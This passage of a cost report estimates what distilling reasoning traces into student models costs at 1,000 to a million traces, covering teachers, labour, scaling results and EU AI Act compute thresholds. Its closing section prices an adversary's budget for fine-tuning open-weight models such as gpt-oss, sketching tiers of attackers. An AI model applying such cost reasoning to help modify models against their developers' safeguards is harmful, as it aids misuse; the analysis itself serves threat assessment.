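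| Evaluation | One to four passes over MedQA's 1,273 test questions | The same | 100 new questions and a model grader, or 200 questions and specialists grading 15 students |
| Engineering | 16 to 160 hours | 16 to 160 hours | 500 to 3,000 hours |

Two further assumptions apply only to the new recipe: each question gets 16 answers, and a quarter of the extra training runs need newly generated traces. Because of the second, the team buys 2 to 4.5 times as many traces as the final dataset requires.

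| Item | 1,000 traces | 10,000 traces | 100,000 traces | 1,000,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public recipe** | | | | |
| Questions | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Traces, open teacher | $4–$18 | $41–$182 | $410–$1,820 | $4,100–$18,200 |
| Traces, closed teacher | $140–$600 | $1,400–$6,000 | $14,000–$60,000 | $140,000–$600,000 |
| Curation | Near $0 | Near $0 | Near $0 | Near $0 |
| Training runs | $10–$43 | $96–$432 | $960–$4,320 | $9,600–$43,200 |
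| Evaluation | $12–$49 | $12–$49 | $12–$49 | $12–$49 |
| Labour | $1,600–$16,000 | $1,600–$16,000 | $1,600–$16,000 | $1,600–$16,000 |
| **Total, open teacher** | **$1,600–$16,100** | **$1,700–$16,700** | **$3,000–$22,200** | **$15,300–$77,400** |
| **Total, closed teacher** | **$1,800–$16,700** | **$3,100–$22,500** | **$16,600–$80,400** | **$151,000–$659,000** |
| **New recipe** | | | | |
| Questions | $0–$7,800 | $0–$78,000 | $20–$781,000 | $200–$7.8 million |
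| Traces | $8–$2,700 | $82–$27,000 | $820–$270,000 | $8,200–$2.7 million |
| Curation | $3,400–$20,800 | $3,500–$208,000 | $5,300–$2.1 million | $23,300–$20.8 million |
| Training runs | $48–$324 | $480–$3,240 | $4,800–$32,400 | $48,000–$324,000 |
| Evaluation | $10,000–$70,000 | $10,000–$70,000 | $10,000–$70,000 | $10,000–$70,000 |
| Labour | $50,000–$300,000 | $50,000–$300,000 | $50,000–$300,000 | $50,000–$300,000 |
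| **Total** | **$63,000–$402,000** | **$64,000–$687,000** | **$71,000–$3.5 million** | **$140,000–$32 million** |

Each low total uses the cheapest value for every assumption, and each high total uses the most expensive, so most projects' costs would fall well inside the range.

With an open teacher, labour is the largest item up to 100,000 traces, but training makes up more than half the total at a million. With a closed teacher, labour is still the largest item at 10,000 traces, but the traces account for at least three quarters of the total at 100,000 and more than 90% at a million.

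Someone who works unpaid can leave labour out. Repeating a public recipe with 1,000 traces from an open teacher then costs $26 to $111, in the same range as the headline figures for s1. The same person would pay $1,500 to $6,500 for 10,000 traces from a closed teacher, including training and tests.

The public recipe can avoid question costs even at a million traces. The three medical exam sets in *Compress-Distill* contain about 193,000 training questions, so 1.25 million requests means asking each one six or seven times. The English-Swedish project asked each question five times, but it kept only one teacher's reasoning, so only about 58% of its examples include a reasoning trace.

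In the new recipe, engineers' salaries are the largest cost at every size if the team checks only a sample of traces. If specialists check every trace, their fees overtake salaries between 10,000 and 100,000 traces. Checking a million traces would take them about 208,000 hours, so the $32 million figure is best read as a reason to check samples or questions instead.

One specialist per trace may not be enough either. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* notes that people who can check medical reasoning step by step are scarce, and cites a study of cognitive diagnosis in which 298 of 635 cases needed a conference call to settle. If a second specialist had to check the same share of traces, checking would cost nearly 50% more.

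### Which assumptions matter most

The baseline for comparing the assumptions is a project between the extremes, with a closed teacher at $20 per million tokens, public questions with answer keys, five runs on the same traces and 160 hours of engineering. With 100,000 traces, it costs about $40,900: $20,000 for traces, $16,000 for labour, $4,800 for training and $60 for tests. The next table changes one assumption at a time and ranks the assumptions by the difference between the lowest and highest totals.

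| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Total for 100,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 160 hours | 16 to 3,000 hours | $26,500–$324,900 |
| Yield | 0.8 | 0.95 to 0.2 | $37,700–$100,900 |
| Trace length | 8,000 tokens | 2,000 to 16,000 tokens | $22,300–$65,700 |
| Token price | $20 per million | $0.41 to $30 | $21,300–$50,900 |
| Run multiplier | 5 | 1 to 15 | $37,000–$50,500 |

Labour comes first because nobody knows in advance how long a project will take, and yield second because it can be arbitrarily low. At s1's yield of 1.7%, the same project would cost about $960,000.

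This ranking depends on how wide a range each assumption gets, and on the size of the dataset. Doubling the cost of each item gives a fairer comparison:

| Change | Increase at 1,000 traces | At 100,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces twice as long | 2% | 61% | 94% |
| Token price doubled, or yield halved | 1% | 49% | 76% |
| Labour doubled | 98% | 39% | 6% |
| Run multiplier doubled | under 1% | 12% | 18% |

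Trace length affects the budget more than price does, because longer traces also make training more expensive. For a small project, labour is the only cost that matters much. A team with 1,000 traces should therefore buy from whichever teacher works best and run as many comparisons as it has time for.

Token prices will probably keep falling for any given level of ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, the $20,000 of traces in the 100,000-trace project would cost $2,000 to $4,000 a year later. The project's total cost would drop by about 40%, to between $22,900 and $24,900, most of it for labour. The total would fall by 61% to 68% for the million-trace project and by about 1% for the 1,000-trace project.

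The saving may come from using fewer tokens rather than from a lower price per token. In Epoch AI's example, one model needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a model released eight months later needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. A buyer who expects only cheaper tokens would misjudge the budget, because shorter traces also cost less to train on.

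Epoch AI warns that the trend might slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models. The trend also does little for a buyer who always wants the newest teacher. It barely lowers the cost of the expert-checked recipe, where even free tokens would cut the high total for 100,000 traces by only about 8%.

### What larger datasets have bought

The s1 paper compares several models with 32 billion parameters on AIME24. The results date from early 2025 and are no longer current, but few other comparisons cover such a wide range of dataset sizes. The last column gives the estimated cost of each model's traces under this report's assumptions, at $20 per million tokens, rather than what the developers paid.

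| Model | Traces | AIME24 | Equivalent trace cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | 0 | 26.7% | $0 |
| s1 without the "Wait" device | 1,000 | 50.0% | $200 |
| s1 with the "Wait" device | 1,000 | 56.7% | $200 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | $3,400 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | $3,400 |
| DeepSeek's R1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | $160,000 |

Leaving out Sky-T1 would give a misleading curve, with scores rising steadily from 26.7% to 56.7%, 63.3% and 72.6%. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B trained on about the same number of traces, yet their scores are 20 points apart. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of Bespoke-32B, whereas Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview and s1 from Gemini.

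The "Wait" device adds 6.7 points to s1's score by making the student use more compute on each problem, so this gain doesn't come from the number of traces. The scores for the other distilled models also come from their developers' own reports.

The two models taught by R1 give a better comparison. The one trained on 800,000 traces scored 9.3 points higher than the one trained on 17,000, or about three problems out of 30, though the two projects used different questions. In s1, with a single teacher, the model trained on the full pool of 59,000 traces solved only one more problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

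Smaller students seem to gain more from extra data. Guha and colleagues report scores on the 2025 AIME for four generations of their 7-billion-parameter model:

- 12.7% with 17,000 traces
- 25.3% with 114,000
- 38.7% with 1 million
- 53.3% with 1.2 million

The last step added only a fifth more data, but the score rose by nearly 15 points. By then the team had also changed the recipe and the teacher, and those changes probably explain most of the gain.

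Newer experiments hold the recipe fixed. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains two students on random subsets of one dataset. As the training set grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 71.8% to 79.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.9% to 80.6% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. The last increase in size added only 0.4 and 0.1 points, respectively. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small could be noise, but the gains level off for both students.

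*MedVerse* (2026) gives a similar curve for medical questions:

| Training examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 29.2% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 38.7% | 39.2% |

The first extra thousand examples added 3.3 points and the last 6,000 added half a point, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that performance has not levelled off at 14,000 examples.

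A student that already knows the field has even less to gain. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 student was trained on DeepSeek's answers to MedQA training questions. Its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.2%, but the share of its reasoning steps containing errors also rose, from 22.8% to 30.6%. MedQA has about 10,000 training questions, so the traces would cost at most $182 from an open teacher, and the result may not be worth more than that.

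Training repeatedly on a small set of traces may be a better use of the money than buying more. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave each student model the same number of training updates but varied the number of different traces. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on AIME24, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 32 epochs on 1,600 traces, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Training costs the same either way, but at $20 per million tokens, the small set of traces would cost $320 and the large one $10,240.

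Part of the difference comes from students that never finish their answers. After one epoch, only 24% of the student's attempts ended properly, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Training for more epochs on a large dataset would presumably fix that too, so the experiment shows that one epoch is too few, not that extra traces are useless. At 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 traces raised the average from 26.1% to 35.5% with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B.

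Training for too many epochs can also lower scores. Qwen3-8B's average peaked at 37.6% with 16 epochs and fell to 30.4% with 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping once the student predicts nearly every token of its training data correctly. For the 32-billion-parameter student in this budget, 16 epochs on 1,000 traces would cost about $51, while another 1,000 traces from the closed teacher would cost $200, so it makes sense to try the extra epochs first.

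### How the runs compare with legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and it uses training compute to identify the most powerful ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out three figures:

- Above 10²³ FLOP, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose.
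- Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, which brings further duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting.
- Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If modifiers don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, they use a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk.

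If the 32-billion-parameter student saw 10 trillion tokens in pretraining, that would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the one-third threshold would be 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares one training run with this threshold and with the lower fallback of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Kept traces | FLOP for one run | Share of the one-third threshold | Share of the lower fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0007% | 0.014% |
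| 10,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.007% | 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 0.7% | 14% |

Reaching the one-third threshold would take about 139 million traces, and reaching the fallback would take about 7 million.

Counting more of the work would hardly change this. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the parameters, which leaves out generating the traces. For a model that may pose systemic risk, they also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. With a teacher that uses 17 billion parameters per token, like the Qwen3.5-397B model in *Compress-Distill*, a million kept traces would add about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 7% of one training run. Fifteen runs on a million traces would together exceed the fallback, but the guidelines exclude failed experiments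 whose results the developer throws away. They also exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

Training on any of the four datasets would therefore not make a distiller a provider under the compute criterion. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning was meant to fall below the threshold so that developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. The Commission expects the rule to matter more as people use more compute to modify models.

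The criterion is only indicative, however. The guidelines' underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. s1 nearly doubled its student's AIME24 score with a run far below every threshold, so compute is a poor proxy for the effect of distillation on a single skill. The guidelines are also not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

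### How the totals compare with an attacker's budget

OpenAI's researchers assumed that an adversary modifying gpt-oss would have a seven-figure GPU budget. At $3 per GPU-hour, the low end of that budget, $1 million, would pay for about 104 training runs on a million traces each. Training costs only $324,000 even in the most expensive version of the new recipe.

Such an adversary could easily afford SFT at any of the four dataset sizes and would have money left over, which fits the researchers' decision to focus on reinforcement learning.

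The budget also gives rough prices for the tiers of actors that Concordia AI and Z.AI describe. A skilled developer with one machine could repeat a public recipe with 10,000 traces, since one run takes about 32 GPU-hours and the developer does most of the work. A new recipe of the same size costs $64,000 to $687,000, which looks more like a professional team's project. Having specialists check 100,000 traces raises the total to $3.5 million, of which GPUs account for about 1%. An adversary with a large GPU budget but no specialists would still lack the most expensive part of such a project.
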